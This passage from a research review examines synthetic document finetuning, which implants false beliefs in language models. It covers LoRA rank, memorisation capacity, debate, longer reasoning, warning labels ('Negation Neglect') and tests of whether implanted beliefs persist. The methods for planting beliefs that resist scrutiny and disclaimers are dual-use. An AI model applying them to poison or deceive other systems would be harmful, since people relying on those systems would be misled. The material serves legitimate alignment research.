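LoRA introduces a confound of its own. An adapter of rank r on a square matrix of width d has 2rd trainable numbers. As a share of the d² numbers in the matrix, that is

2rd/d² = 2r/d

At a fixed rank, a wider model has more trainable parameters, but fewer relative to its original weights. The table shows this for rank 64, along with the rank needed to bring the ratio back to 6.25%.

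| Width | Numbers in the matrix | Trainable numbers at rank 64 | Share | Rank for 6.25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 4,194,304 | 262,144 | 6.25% | 64 |
| 4,096 | 16,777,216 | 524,288 | 3.13% | 128 |
| 8,192 | 67,108,864 | 1,048,576 | 1.56% | 256 |

The widest model's adapter therefore has four times as many trainable parameters as the narrowest one's, but they are only a quarter as large a share of the model's total. A fixed rank could favour the larger model if the number of trainable parameters matters, because its adapter has more room to store the claim, or the smaller model if the share matters, because its adapter can alter more of the model's behaviour. Slocum and colleagues usually used rank 64, and if they used it at every size, their comparison includes both differences.

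The adapter's capacity to store the claim probably isn't the main problem, since even rank-1 adapters, with only 16,384 trainable parameters on a matrix of width 8,192, could implant a strong belief given enough passes over the training data. But rank-1 adapters learned more slowly, so in a comparison after a single pass, the adapter's effect on learning speed could be mistaken for an effect of model size on belief.

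Raising the rank in proportion to the width would equalise the adapter's share of the parameters, but it can also change how fast the adapter learns. Many LoRA implementations multiply the adapter's output by α/r, where α is a constant the user chooses. If r rises from 64 to 256 and α stays the same, the multiplier falls to a quarter. The experimenter would therefore need to retune the learning rate for each combination of size and rank.

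The most practical check is to run the comparison at a fixed rank, again at a fixed share and, for models that are small enough, with all the weights trainable. If belief changes with size in the same direction each time, the adapter is unlikely to be responsible. Full training is especially worth including for egregious claims, which Wang and colleagues implanted more strongly that way than with LoRA. If an apparent difference between sizes disappeared under full training, it would be due to LoRA rather than to the models' beliefs.

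### Claims, runs and baselines

Six claims are too few to estimate a modest effect of size, because the effect is likely to vary from claim to claim. Suppose belief is 10 points higher on average in a large model than in a small one, and this difference has a standard deviation of 15 points across claims. With six claims, the 95% confidence interval is about 10 ± 16 points, which includes zero. With 24 claims, it is about 10 ± 6. Asking hundreds of questions about each of the six claims would not help much, because it would measure the effect on those six more precisely without showing how size affects belief in other claims.

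Researchers should also repeat each training run with a different random seed, which changes the adapter's starting values and can change the order of the documents. Souly, Rando and colleagues trained three models for each setting in their poisoning experiments. Generating a new set of documents for some of the repeats would be better still, because one set may happen to state a claim more clearly than another. Without repeats, researchers can't tell whether a dip at one size, like the one at 3B in *Layer of Truth*, would happen again.

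Each size also needs its own baseline. In *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?*, the 8B model started out further from believing the cake claim than the 3B model, so equal belief rates after training would mean training had moved the 8B model more.

With enough claims, a researcher can estimate the effects of size and prior plausibility together. Let p be the belief rate after fine-tuning, S the base-10 logarithm of the number of parameters, and x the log-odds that the model gave to the false answer beforehand. A simple model is

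logit(p) = a + bS + cx + dSx

The effect of making the model ten times larger is then b + dx. If d is positive, increasing size helps less for less plausible claims, and may hurt for claims that are implausible enough.

If b is 0.3 and d is 0.2, the effect of size depends on the claim. For a claim to which the model originally assigned the same probability as the truth, x is 0, and a tenfold increase in size raises the log-odds of belief by 0.3. For a claim to which it assigned odds of about 1 to 55, x is −4, and the same increase lowers the log-odds by 0.5. Fine-tuning would then implant neutral claims more easily in larger models and absurd claims less easily, so both of the opposing expectations about size would be right, but for different claims.

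Larger models may find the cake claim unlikely because they know more about baking, and this is one way size can produce resistance. Holding x fixed removes that part of the effect, because it compares models for which the claim was equally plausible. A researcher should therefore also fit the equation without x, using only implausible claims. If belief falls with size in that fit but not when x is included, larger models resist these claims because they started out more certain of the truth, not because they learn less from the documents.

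## Whether storage capacity is the limit

Estimates of how much information language models can hold make it very unlikely that a small model fails to keep an implanted belief because it lacks room to store a single belief. Size does affect how fast a model memorises and how much of its training text it can recite, and either effect could be mistaken for a difference in belief.

### Measuring capacity in bits

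Memorisation capacity is the amount of information, in bits, that a model can store about its training data. Researchers measure it by using the model to compress text. If the model assigns probability p to a token, a compressor using the model's predictions needs −log₂ p bits to encode that token. A memorised text has a short encoding because the model assigns high probabilities to its tokens.

An ordinary text can also have a short encoding because the model knows English. To rule this out, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on random tokens. Each sequence had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carried log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits and each sequence carried 704. No sequence helps to predict another. If a trained model can encode one in 100 bits, it must have stored the other 604. For N sequences,

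memorised bits = 704N − total length of the encodings

The researchers trained models on larger and larger sets of sequences until this total stopped rising, and took the highest total as the model's capacity. For models with 100,000 to 20 million parameters, capacity averaged 3.51 bits per parameter at 16-bit precision and 3.83 at 32-bit. Doubling the memory used for each parameter raised capacity by only 9%. These figures are lower bounds, since training may not find the most efficient way to store the data.

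In *Physics of Language Models* (2024), Allen-Zhu and Li gave an earlier estimate of 2 bits per parameter. They used facts instead of random tokens, and found that models could use the stored facts flexibly for other tasks. They estimated that a 7B model can hold more knowledge than English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. However, the estimate depends on how often models see each fact. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) notes that models reached 2 bits per parameter after seeing each fact 1,000 times, but only 1 bit after 100 times.

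Other experiments give lower figures. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits per parameter for random labels. Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, found about 0.5 bits for one-layer models and 1 bit for 12-layer models trained on random strings of 100 binary digits. Their count is cruder because they treated a string as fully memorised once the model predicted 90% of its digits, and ignored partly learned strings. The estimates differ by a factor of about seven, but in all these studies capacity grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters.

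### The cost of one belief

Suppose that the universe context for the cake claim is 1,000 tokens long. Llama 3 models have a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so a token carries about 17 bits if all are equally likely, and the whole text carries 17,000 bits. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 1 billion parameters can store 2 billion bits. The universe context would take up

17,000 / 2,000,000,000 = 0.0000085

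or less than 0.001% of that capacity. At 0.5 bits per parameter, the lowest of the estimates, it would take up 0.0034%. Both figures are too high, because the universe context is ordinary English and the model can already predict much of it.

Storing a belief that contradicts what the model knows takes few extra bits. If the model gives "450" a probability of 1%, storing that answer takes at most −log₂ 0.01, or about 6.6 bits. If the probability is one in a million, the maximum is about 20 bits. A belief has to hold in many contexts, so it takes more bits than a single answer, but it would need more than 100,000 times the 17,000-bit estimate to fill a 1B model.

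A pretrained model may already be full, though. Morris and colleagues found that models memorise until they reach capacity, and they point out that one recent 8B model was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which contain far more information than it could store. A new belief might then have to displace something else, but only a tiny fraction of what the model holds. With LoRA, the adapter also adds some capacity.

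### How much an adapter can hold

Adapters are much smaller than models, so they are a harder test of whether storage matters. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) measured adapter capacity with the same random-token method and found 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trainable parameter, compared with 3.95 for full fine-tuning of the same small model.

The table compares several capacities with the 17,000-bit universe context. The first three rows use measurements by Tan and colleagues, and the last two assume 2 bits per parameter.

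| What is trained | Trainable parameters | Capacity in bits | Universe contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 190 prompt vectors on a 2.2M model | 36,480 | 6,900 | 0.4 |
| Rank-1 adapter on a 2.2M model | 12,288 | 29,000 | 1.7 |
| Rank-1 adapter on Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 1.15 million | 2.3 million | 136 |
| Rank-1 adapter on Llama 3.3 70B | 13 million | 26 million | 1,500 |
| All the weights of a 1B model | 1 billion | 2 billion | 118,000 |

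If the rank-1 adapter that Slocum and colleagues trained covered every linear layer, as the Llama row assumes, it had room to store the cake claim many times over. This supports the view that it needed ten passes to implant a strong belief because it learned slowly.

The same arithmetic suggests that this adapter didn't memorise its training documents word for word. The 20 million tokens of synthetic documents carry up to 340 million bits, 13 times what the adapter could hold. Even if the original model predicted the text so well that each token added only 2 bits, the documents would carry 40 million bits. The adapter must have stored much less than the full text, and it still produced a strong belief. This estimate is rough because Tan and colleagues didn't measure adapters on models larger than 1.5B.

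Their capacity figures also come from training designed to fill the adapter. They used a learning rate of 0.003 for most Qwen runs, 300 times the rate that Wang and colleagues used for SDF on open-weight models. On the 2.2M model, measured capacity was 14–34% lower after 16,000 steps than after 256,000. A typical SDF run therefore probably leaves much of an adapter's capacity unused.

How much an adapter can store also depends on which layers it is attached to. A transformer alternates between attention layers, which carry information from one token to another, and MLP layers, which process each token's activations separately. With roughly the same number of trainable parameters, adapters on the MLP layers of the 2.2M model stored 1.5 times as much as adapters on its attention layers, and in Qwen 2.5 0.5B they stored more than four times as much. A researcher who adapts only the attention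 layers could therefore conclude that a model resists an implanted belief when the adapter lacks the capacity to store it.

### When storage could matter

Storage could become a limit when implanting thousands of unrelated claims. At 17,000 bits each, 10,000 universe contexts would take 170 million bits. That is 8.5% of the capacity of a 1B model, but 74 times what the rank-1 adapter on Qwen 2.5 1.5B can hold. Adapters of the same rank have more capacity on larger models, so with that many claims, this difference could be mistaken for evidence that larger models more readily adopt implanted beliefs.

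Even a whole model may be too small to store a very large collection of facts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate that memorising every fact in Wikidata, a public database, would take about 1,000 billion parameters and 100 passes through the data. Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, in which capacity fell from 2 bits per parameter to 1 with fewer passes, suggest that a model trained with fewer passes would reach its limit sooner.

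### Larger models memorise faster

Extra storage doesn't explain why larger models need fewer repetitions to memorise a text. Nguyen and colleagues found that larger models also need fewer repetitions to memorise random binary strings. These strings have no patterns, so being better at exploiting the patterns of language can't be the whole explanation either.

Nguyen and colleagues trained models on 100,000 strings, some of which appeared far more often than others. The models memorised the common strings first. They memorised the rare ones later, after fewer presentations of each, which suggested that memorising some strings had made it easier to memorise others. To test this, the researchers replaced all the strings partway through training. Accuracy fell to chance, but then rose much faster than it had at the start. They call this effect meta-memorisation. After the switch, the largest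 one-layer model, with 57 million parameters, memorised some strings from a single presentation.

The researchers derived how quickly memorisation speeds up. The string ranked k in frequency appears with probability proportional to 1/k, and the number of presentations it needs falls roughly as k^−α. If the number of bits that a model memorises per training step grows as t^β, where t is the number of steps so far, then

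β = α/(1 − α)

The measured α was about 0.7 for 12-layer models and 0.85 for one-layer models, which gives β of about 2.3 and 5.7. These exponents were similar at every model size, but in larger models the speed-up continued further down the list of strings.

Their explanation is that the attention layers learn a general way to identify a string from its opening digits, and the MLP layers store what comes next. In one test, they trained a model on one set of strings and then on a second, by which point it had forgotten the first. When they restored the MLP weights from before the second round of training, the model could predict the first set better than chance. Larger models can pass more identifying information from attention to the MLP layers, which would explain why they learn faster.

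If pretraining on ordinary text has a similar effect, a larger model would start SDF better at storing new claims and would need fewer documents. That fits the results on uptake, but it is an extrapolation. The random strings contradicted nothing the models knew. Nguyen and colleagues also used one learning rate for every size, and they left their largest models out of the main comparison because those models failed to converge at that rate.

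Storing an answer may take far fewer examples than SDF uses. Tan and colleagues planted secret codes in the fine-tuning data of Qwen 2.5 0.5B, each as the answer to a fixed question. After the model had seen a code 12 times, its adapter held 5.4 of the 6.6 bits in a random two-digit code on average, and 18.9 of the 26.4 bits in an eight-digit code.

A temperature such as 450 contains at most about 10 bits of information, so a few dozen exposures might be enough for a model to learn to give it in answer to one fixed question. In SDF, however, models typically needed thousands of documents before they showed belief. Differences in learning rate may explain part of the gap. Most of the documents are probably needed to make the model prefer the new answer to the old one and use it in unfamiliar contexts, and a measure of storage is little help in estimating how many that takes.

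### Fine-tuning by method and size

Three 2025 studies compared how much models of different sizes memorise during fine-tuning. None of them implanted false claims, and each measured memorisation differently.

The most direct measure is whether a model can recite its training text. In *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning*, Slack and Al Moubayed (2025) trained all the weights of several models on up to 5,000 examples. They gave each model 12 to 20 tokens from a training example and checked whether it reproduced the next 20 exactly. Among the Pythia models, which share the same pretraining data, the rate of exact reproduction was 12.2% at 2.8B, 16.0% at 6.9B and 21.8% at 12B. For Llama 3, it rose from 18.0% at 8B to 25.7% at 70B. Much of this memorisation happened in the first few passes through the training data, often before the models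 reached their best scores on new examples.

Hou, Wu and colleagues (2025) used membership inference, a way to guess from a model's predictions whether a text was in its training data, in *Impact of Fine-Tuning Methods on Memorization in Large Language Models*. The score is the probability that the method rates a randomly chosen training text as more likely to be training data than a randomly chosen new text, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The table gives their results after five training passes over Wikipedia text.

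| Model | All weights | Output layer only | LoRA | Prompt tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 117M | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| GPT-2, 345M | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| GPT-2, 762M | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| GPT-2, 1.5B | 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3, 1B | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Llama 2, 7B | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.48 |

Memorisation rose steeply with model size under full fine-tuning. Prompt tuning, which trains only a few vectors placed before the input, produced almost no detectable memorisation at any size. LoRA seems to have a threshold between 1B and 7B parameters, and Hou and colleagues suggest that it needs a larger parameter budget before it memorises much.

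That threshold is doubtful. The LoRA adapters covered only parts of the attention layers, where adapters store less, so a different placement might have left traces in the small models too. The 7B result is also unstable. In a separate comparison of placements, Hou and colleagues report only 0.55 for an attention adapter with the same model, dataset and test. Adapting the projection layers instead raised the score to 0.58, and adapting both raised it to 0.62.

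In the third study, *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks*, Ruan, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured a less obvious kind of memorisation. They fine-tuned models on worked mathematics problems. After many passes through the training data, the models still answered new problems correctly, but they gave much lower probabilities to the reference solutions, which often reached the answer by a different method. The researchers call this over-memorisation and track it with perplexity, which is high when a model gives a text low probability.

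In LoRA fine-tuning of Qwen 2.5 models at 0.5B, 1.5B and 3B, the larger models over-memorised more. Their perplexity on new problems started lower than the smaller models' but rose faster and ended substantially higher. However, the larger models also did best at smaller learning rates, so at any shared rate they may have been further past their best point, and the result could partly reflect overtraining.

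### Reciting a document and using its content

Memorising a document is different from being able to use what it says, and a model can do either without the other. Morris and colleagues found that membership inference could identify some models' training texts with a score of 0.97, although those models could recite none of them. When they trained models on very large sets of text, the models could complete new passages about as often as passages from their training data. Those completions came from general knowledge of language rather than memory of a particular document.

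A model fine-tuned to hold a belief might store the training documents in a form that helps it answer only familiar questions. Ruan and colleagues' work on over-memorisation gives some idea of what this could look like. They compared Llama 3.1 8B after three training passes and after ten. Its accuracy on a familiar set of mathematics problems was almost the same, at 75.6% and 76.4%, but its average on six less familiar sets fell from 60.2% to 58.1%. Adding a harmless opening sentence to the familiar problems also hurt the ten-pass model more, leaving it 1.7 points behind the three-pass model on average. These losses are small, and scores rose on one of the six sets, but a test on only the original familiar problems would have missed the losses.

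Similarly, extra training passes on the cake claim might keep the belief rate on plain questions near 100% while making the model less likely to use 450°F in smart-oven code. Larger models might be more prone to this if they over-memorise sooner. Nobody has tested the idea. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, more passes raised belief on every test, but those tests asked about the claim directly.

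Ample capacity might make the problem worse. On ordinary text, Morris and colleagues found that models began to generalise once the training data exceeded their capacity. They mention the theory that a model without room to store every example separately has to find what the examples share. A 1B model could store all 340 million bits of a typical SDF corpus in about a sixth of its capacity, so the variety of the documents, rather than a lack of space, would have to force it to extract the general claim.

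An experimenter could test whether storage capacity is the limit by giving models of several sizes the opening tokens of their fine-tuning documents, then measuring how much of the rest they recite and how often they use the implanted claim in related tasks. If larger models recited more but didn't use the claim more often, they would have memorised more of the documents without believing the claim any more deeply.

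## Whether stronger reasoning or warnings undo the belief

Larger models usually reason better, know more and recognise text marked as false more easily, and any of these abilities might undo an implanted belief. Tests that use arguments or extra reasoning measure depth, because they take place after fine-tuning has put the belief in the weights. Warnings in the training documents affect uptake, since they are present while the belief is forming.

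### Arguing with the model

Slocum and colleagues challenged their Llama 3.3 70B models in three ways and judged the answers the same way as in the open-ended test. They used the sceptical system prompt, which told the model that its recent fine-tuning had included something false. They also gave the model a passage that assumed the implanted claim and asked it to point out what was false. Finally, they had Claude 4 Sonnet argue with the model for four turns, pointing out contradictions the claim causes.

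Whether SDF models kept an implanted belief depended mainly on how plausible the claim was. They usually kept believing subtle claims and claims about recent events under all three kinds of challenge, but they gave up egregious claims more often. When they had to criticise a passage, they typically found nothing wrong with the implanted claim unless it was one of the least plausible.

In the debates, SDF models often argued that Claude was wrong, citing details from the universe context. Implanting a whole story probably helps them do this. A model trained only to answer "450°F" has no reply when an opponent mentions burnt crusts, but one trained on thousands of documents about professional baking can give a reason and cite an authority. Both are invented, but the model cannot check them by argument alone.

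A model can also act on an implanted belief in one context and reject it in another. The model taught a false law of gravity used the inverse-cube law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* lists this dependence on context, along with role-play, among the problems that SDF doesn't remove. It suggests that whether a belief varies with context depends mostly on its content, not on where the model got it. The results by plausibility are consistent with this.

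Sutradhar and Roger used cruder pressure, with no arguments. A user asked whether a claim was accurate, then said the claim contradicted reliable sources, and finally said authoritative references stated the opposite and told the model to correct itself. Among Qwen3-8B models with reasoning switched on, those trained with SDF on a single claim resisted this pressure better than the one trained to believe facts in its prompt.

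They also did better in every plausibility class when the user's question assumed the truth. For example, a user might ask for the best ferry routes for seeing New York's skyline. A model that believes New York is in the Himalayas has to correct the user before answering.

The push-back score mixes uptake with robustness, because a conversation counts only if the model asserts the claim at the start and still asserts it at the end. If u is the share of conversations in which it asserts the claim at first, and r is the share of those in which it holds out, then

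score = u · r

In a hypothetical example, one model has an uptake (u) of 0.9 and an r of 0.6, and another has a u of 0.6 and an r of 0.9. Both score 54%, but once they have asserted the claim, the first gives in 40% of the time and the second 10%. A comparison of model sizes would therefore need to report u and r separately.

A model that keeps asserting a claim when challenged might still represent it internally as false. Sutradhar and Roger looked for this with a Jacobian lens, which translates activations in the middle layers into words that the model is disposed to produce. They measured how strongly words such as "false" and "mistaken" came up while the model answered. These words came up no more for a claim implanted by SDF than for true facts, but they still came up for false claims that the model's training hadn't covered. The method would miss doubts that took some other form.

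These push-back results come from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the debate results come from one with 70 billion. The two studies also differ in their claims, questions and kinds of pressure, so comparing them provides little evidence about the effect of size.

### Thinking for longer

If a model holds both the implanted claim and knowledge that contradicts it, more thought might let it notice the conflict. Slocum and colleagues tested this in Qwen3-32B. They implanted six claims, two each from the egregious, subtle and before-cutoff classes, and lengthened the model's reasoning in four ways:

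- They asked it to think for 0, 2, 10 or 30 steps.
- They asked for increasingly long and rigorous analysis from first principles.
- They asked it to think aloud for periods ranging from five seconds to a full working day.
- They forced an exact number of reasoning tokens, by cutting off reasoning that ran long and blocking the token that ends it when it ran short.

In every case, the model was also told to think critically about the question, the reliability of its knowledge and any contradictions with other facts.

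None of these methods consistently lowered belief on open-ended questions in any plausibility class. Extra reasoning also had little effect on the side-by-side test. The researchers did not extend the reasoning past about 1,200 tokens because the model then began to repeat itself.

In 10% of traces or fewer, the model began its reasoning with the true version of a claim and ended with the false one, or the reverse. These switches usually went towards the truth on egregious claims and towards the falsehood on more plausible ones. Even if they had all gone towards the truth, they would have lowered the belief rate by at most ten percentage points.

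Slocum and colleagues give an example in which a model generated nearly 1,000 tokens of reasoning, included the common advice to bake cakes at 350°F, and still settled on 450°F. The model had recalled the right answer but had no good basis for choosing it over the implanted one, because its reasoning relied on the same weights that fine-tuning had changed to support 450°F.

The researchers don't assume this will hold for later models. They suspect that current reasoning training doesn't encourage models to criticise their deeply held beliefs, and that developers may start to train this skill to improve models' judgement. But they also think that doubting firmly held facts may be too narrow a skill for developers to train much. The longest reasoning traces in the test were less than a thousand words, and many newer reasoning models can work for far longer without going in circles.

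The experiment used only one model size, so it can't show whether reasoning weakens beliefs more in larger models. The closest evidence is the comparison of models from 1B to 72B, in which Qwen 3 showed the same trend with reasoning on and off.

### Knowing about the method

Slocum and colleagues found that explaining SDF to models, whether in training or in the prompt, did not weaken the beliefs it implanted. They took the blog post in which Wang and colleagues described SDF and removed its references to the claims they planned to test. They trained some models on 40,000 paraphrases of the post before implanting the claims, to imitate a future model that has learned about SDF in pretraining. They also put the post in the system prompt of models that already had the implanted beliefs.

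Information about the technique isn't enough for a model to identify which of its beliefs came from it. When the researchers asked models what false information they had recently learned in fine-tuning, models trained on synthetic documents alone sometimes mentioned the implanted claim. One listed research on ALS, including the drug Relyvrio, as an area where inaccuracies might occur.

However, the models mentioned the implanted claim about as often when the researchers asked what *true* information they had learned. They were apparently naming a subject that training had made prominent rather than a claim they doubted. Adding web pages and the masked tag almost entirely removed their ability to name the claim. Asking whether the model had any surprising beliefs worked better and often led it to mention the claim, probably because the synthetic documents used so many words expressing surprise.

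Models may trace a claim to its source more easily when the source is in the prompt. With Sutradhar and Roger's method, which puts the claim in the prompt, Qwen3.6-27B went along with the claim in about 90% of answers to simple questions. It did so without naming the prompt as the source in at most 20% of answers, compared with about 76% for the smaller Qwen3-8B after training on 4,000 facts.

This suggests that more capable models better track where a claim came from, although the two models also belong to different generations. An SDF model has no such source to cite, because the documents aren't in its context when it answers.

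### Documents marked as false

Researchers can also give the warning during training. Slocum and colleagues began every synthetic document with a notice that the document was synthetic and was meant to make language models believe something false. A longer version summarised the story and identified the untrue parts. Another called the text "a fake document from Makebelievistan".

None of these notices weakened belief much, except in the egregious claims. The pattern was the same for warnings in synthetic conversations, whether in the user's turn or the assistant's.

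In *Negation Neglect*, Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) found a stronger form of the effect. They made up six claims, including that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100-metre gold medal at the 2024 Olympics and that Queen Elizabeth II wrote a graduate-level textbook on Python programming. They generated documents that treated each claim as true, then added several sentences before and after each document saying that the story was fabricated and that nobody should believe it.

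They trained a separate copy of Qwen3.5-397B-A17B on each claim. The model has 397 billion parameters, of which 17 billion are active per token. To measure belief, they asked 50 questions per claim, some designed to detect a model that merely repeated the claim. The table gives the average belief rates.

| What the model received | Belief rate |
|---|---|
| No documents | 2.5% |
| Marked documents, in the prompt only | 15.3% |
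| Training on marked documents | 88.6% |
| Training on the same documents without the marks | 92.4% |

Training on documents without warnings raised belief in the claims by 89.9 percentage points, and training on documents with warnings raised it by 86.1, so the warnings removed only about 4% of the effect. The model could apparently interpret the warnings, since it rejected most of the claims when the documents with warnings were in its prompt. Repeating the warning immediately before and after every sentence that mentioned the claim made little difference.

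Such a small average drop is hard to reconcile with the large effect that Slocum and colleagues found on egregious claims. The difference may come from the method, because Mayne and colleagues generated documents differently and thought their version implanted beliefs better. If warnings were better at preventing belief in larger models, implanting beliefs should have been harder in the 397B model than in Llama 3.3 70B. It seems to have been easier, but the methods also differed, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of size.

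Saying what really happened reduced belief more than saying that the story was false. When the annotations named the real winner, Noah Lyles, and gave similar corrections for the other claims, the average belief rate was 39.9%. Belief rates were highest for the more plausible claims.

Putting the negation inside the sentence worked best. When new documents described two claims as myths, with wording such as "Ed Sheeran did not win the 100m gold", belief was 0% for one claim and 7% for the other.

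The 7% rate was for the claim that Brennan Holloway, an invented man, works as a dentist. The model denied this in open-ended answers but still supplied "dentist" in fill-in-the-gap questions. When the researchers excluded words related to dentistry from the training loss, the rate fell to 1.6%. The model had probably learned to associate the name with the word rather than to believe the claim.

Mayne and colleagues found Negation Neglect in every model they tested, including Kimi K2.5, GPT-4.1 and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which has 35 billion parameters in total and 3 billion active. In the smaller Qwen model, they also tried other qualifications, such as calling the story fiction or giving the claim a 3% chance of being true. With each one, belief rose from an average of 12.0% to over 97%. The 397B model's 88.6% was measured under different conditions, so comparing these results doesn't show which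 size is more affected by warnings. But they don't suggest that the problem is confined to small models.

### Why training ignores the warning

Part of the explanation lies in what training rewards. If w is the text of the warning and d is the story that follows, the loss for the document is

L = −log p(w) − log p(d | w)

The model can reduce the second term by assigning the story a higher probability after a warning. Neither term directly rewards the model for denying the claim when a user later asks who won the race. In principle, the model could learn to write such stories only after such warnings and still tell users the truth. But a model trained with ordinary SDF could likewise learn to limit the claim to text that follows the masked tag, and models trained with the tag still give the implanted answer without it.

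Mayne and colleagues tested whether a model could learn the documents without believing them. They trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on heavily marked documents claiming that Mount Vesuvius erupted in 2015. At the same time, they trained it on the original model's answers to 150 questions about the claim. None of these answers affirmed it. The trained model denied the claim in conversation, but its loss on new documents still fell from 2.00 to 1.12, the same as without the extra answers. Believing the claim therefore did not help it predict the text.

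When the researchers then removed the extra answers and continued training on the documents, belief rose quickly. They conclude that models have an inductive bias towards representing the claim as true, meaning a built-in preference for that solution over others that fit the data equally well. There is also a solution in which the model denies the claim, but it is unstable under further training. The researchers acknowledge that this explanation is only partial, because it leaves open where the bias comes from.

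Readers questioned whether the result depended on the training method. One suggested that it might occur only with LoRA, which could change behaviour strongly while leaving deeper knowledge alone. The researchers had found stable results at different adapter ranks, but only up to 64, the highest their training service allowed. They agreed that someone should try full fine-tuning, though they would be surprised if it changed the outcome.

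Another reader suggested that a model might update more as a rational reader would if it were trained at lower learning rates, closer to those of pretraining, on a larger and more varied dataset with many negated claims. The researchers agreed that changing the learning rate or spreading the documents through pretraining could matter. They suspect that models have seen too few documents annotated this way to learn what the annotations mean. A small attempt to teach models this meaning gave mixed or negative results.

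Models don't believe Harry Potter is real, even though labels of fiction have so little effect. The researchers' explanation is that pretraining text includes many documents that coherently describe Harry Potter as fiction. In an informal test, they mixed equal numbers of documents that affirmed a claim and documents that denied it in the same sentence that stated it. Belief in the more egregious claims ended up near zero. Ordinary text may therefore keep a model from believing most fictions, even though a warning attached to a convincing story doesn't.

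One of the researchers also described a case in which reasoning did lead a model to reject an implanted claim. After SDF on a story about a magnitude 9 earthquake destroying San Francisco in 2023, Kimi K2.5 often mentioned the earthquake in its reasoning and then dismissed it as fiction, for instance as the plot of the 2015 film *San Andreas*. The researcher now thinks the learning rate was probably too low, so the belief may have been weak to begin with. Even so, the case shows that a model can remember an implanted claim in detail and still reject it, and a model that knows more films has more plots it could mistake for the source of such a claim.

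### Training the model to pretend

Slocum and colleagues found that an instruction to pretend could keep models from adopting false beliefs. They trained models on conversations whose system prompt gave the false universe context, said that it was false and told the assistant to act as if it were true. When tested without the prompt, the models didn't believe claims from any of the plausibility classes. A similar instruction at the top of synthetic documents prevented belief in the egregious claims and substantially lowered scores on the side-by-side test, but it didn't eliminate belief altogether.

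The researchers suggest that in conversations the training changes how the model plays a role, but not its normal, truthful behaviour. If they are right, a future model might resist SDF by treating the documents as a role without being told to. The results with ordinary disclaimers suggest that recognising a document as false is not enough to make current models do this.

A simpler explanation is that the system prompt already contained the story, so the model could take its answers from the prompt and had little to store in its weights. Translation similarly taught models few facts in the experiments by Jan and colleagues. An informal result from Mayne and colleagues supports this explanation. They put a paragraph describing the claim in the user's message, left that paragraph out of the training loss and trained the model to write a whole document in reply. This prevented the model from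 taking up the claim at all.

Copying could also explain why the instruction worked less well in documents, if training on the documents included predicting the story's summary as well as the text below it. An experimenter could tell the two explanations apart by keeping the instruction to pretend but leaving the story out of the prompt.

The instruction has a different effect if researchers use it to generate the training data and then delete it. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) tested this with Qwen3.6-27B and 12 recent events. They generated one set of false data with a prompt that told a model to assert the false outcome and never admit it was false. They generated another with a prompt that described a world in which that outcome had happened, along with its consequences. They removed both prompts before fine-tuning, and both datasets taught the model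 to assert the false outcome.

To find out how much belief in the truth remained, they ran true and false statements about each event through a truth probe and calculated

surviving belief = (mean score of true statements − mean score of false statements) / s

where s is the standard deviation of the probe's scores on unrelated text. A positive value means that the probe still rates the truth above the implanted claim. Most models trained on the coherent story came out below zero, while the instructed data left more of the old belief in place.

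The deleted instruction can't have acted on the model directly, so the difference must come from the text generated with it. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues found that a classifier that only counted words could tell the two datasets apart. The story-based data probably gave the model more consequences and supporting details to connect with the false outcome, as a universe context does in SDF. On this evidence, a coherent account of a false world displaces the truth more than repeated assertion does, even when both produce the same answer to a plain question.

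## Whether the belief survives further training

Further training changes a model's weights, so it might remove a belief that survived every debate. Researchers could test directly how this depends on size by implanting the same claims in models of different sizes from one family, training them all further on other data, and comparing how much of the beliefs remains. As of October 2026, no published study appears to have done this with SDF beliefs. The available evidence comes from related experiments on false statements in pretraining data, memorised text, deliberate unlearning and the loss of ordinary facts.

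### Setting up the test

The experimenter first implants a claim so that every model has the same belief rate, say 80%. One way is to save copies of each model during this training and keep the copy closest to 80%. The target should be well below 100%, because two models that both score 99% can differ greatly in how strongly they prefer the false answer, and the one with the weaker preference will probably lose it sooner.

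Matching the rates this way means the models may train on different numbers of documents. If a large model reaches 80% after 3,000 documents and a small one needs 6,000, the large model has learned from less varied evidence, which might make its belief easier to remove. The experimenter should therefore also run a version in which every model gets the same documents, even though the starting rates will then differ. If the same model size keeps the belief better in both versions, the number of documents probably isn't the reason.

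The right kind of further training depends on what the experiment is meant to test. Training on web pages that never mention baking tests whether the 450°F belief fades when nothing contradicts it. Training on ordinary post-training data, such as example conversations, tests whether the belief would survive the process that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. Training on real cake recipes tests how much correction it takes to restore the belief in 350°F. A belief could easily survive a billion tokens of unrelated text but disappear after a few hundred recipes.

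If the experimenter implanted the belief with LoRA, its survival also depends on which parameters the later training can change. If the adapter BA stays frozen while a second adapter is trained on the new data, the second can counteract the first but can't overwrite it. Merging BA into the original weights and then training all of them is more likely to erase the belief.

The experimenter would test each model before implanting the belief, immediately afterwards, and then at widening intervals, such as after 100, 300, 1,000 and 3,000 steps of further training. The first tests are close together because models may lose much of the belief early. Each size also needs a control model that gets the further training without the implanted belief, since the new data may change how often a model outputs 450°F. The experimenter would also need to choose learning rates as carefully as in any other comparison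 of model sizes.

### How the measure can decide the answer

A natural summary is the retained share, the part of the original increase in belief that is still there:

retained share = (later − baseline)/(initial − baseline)

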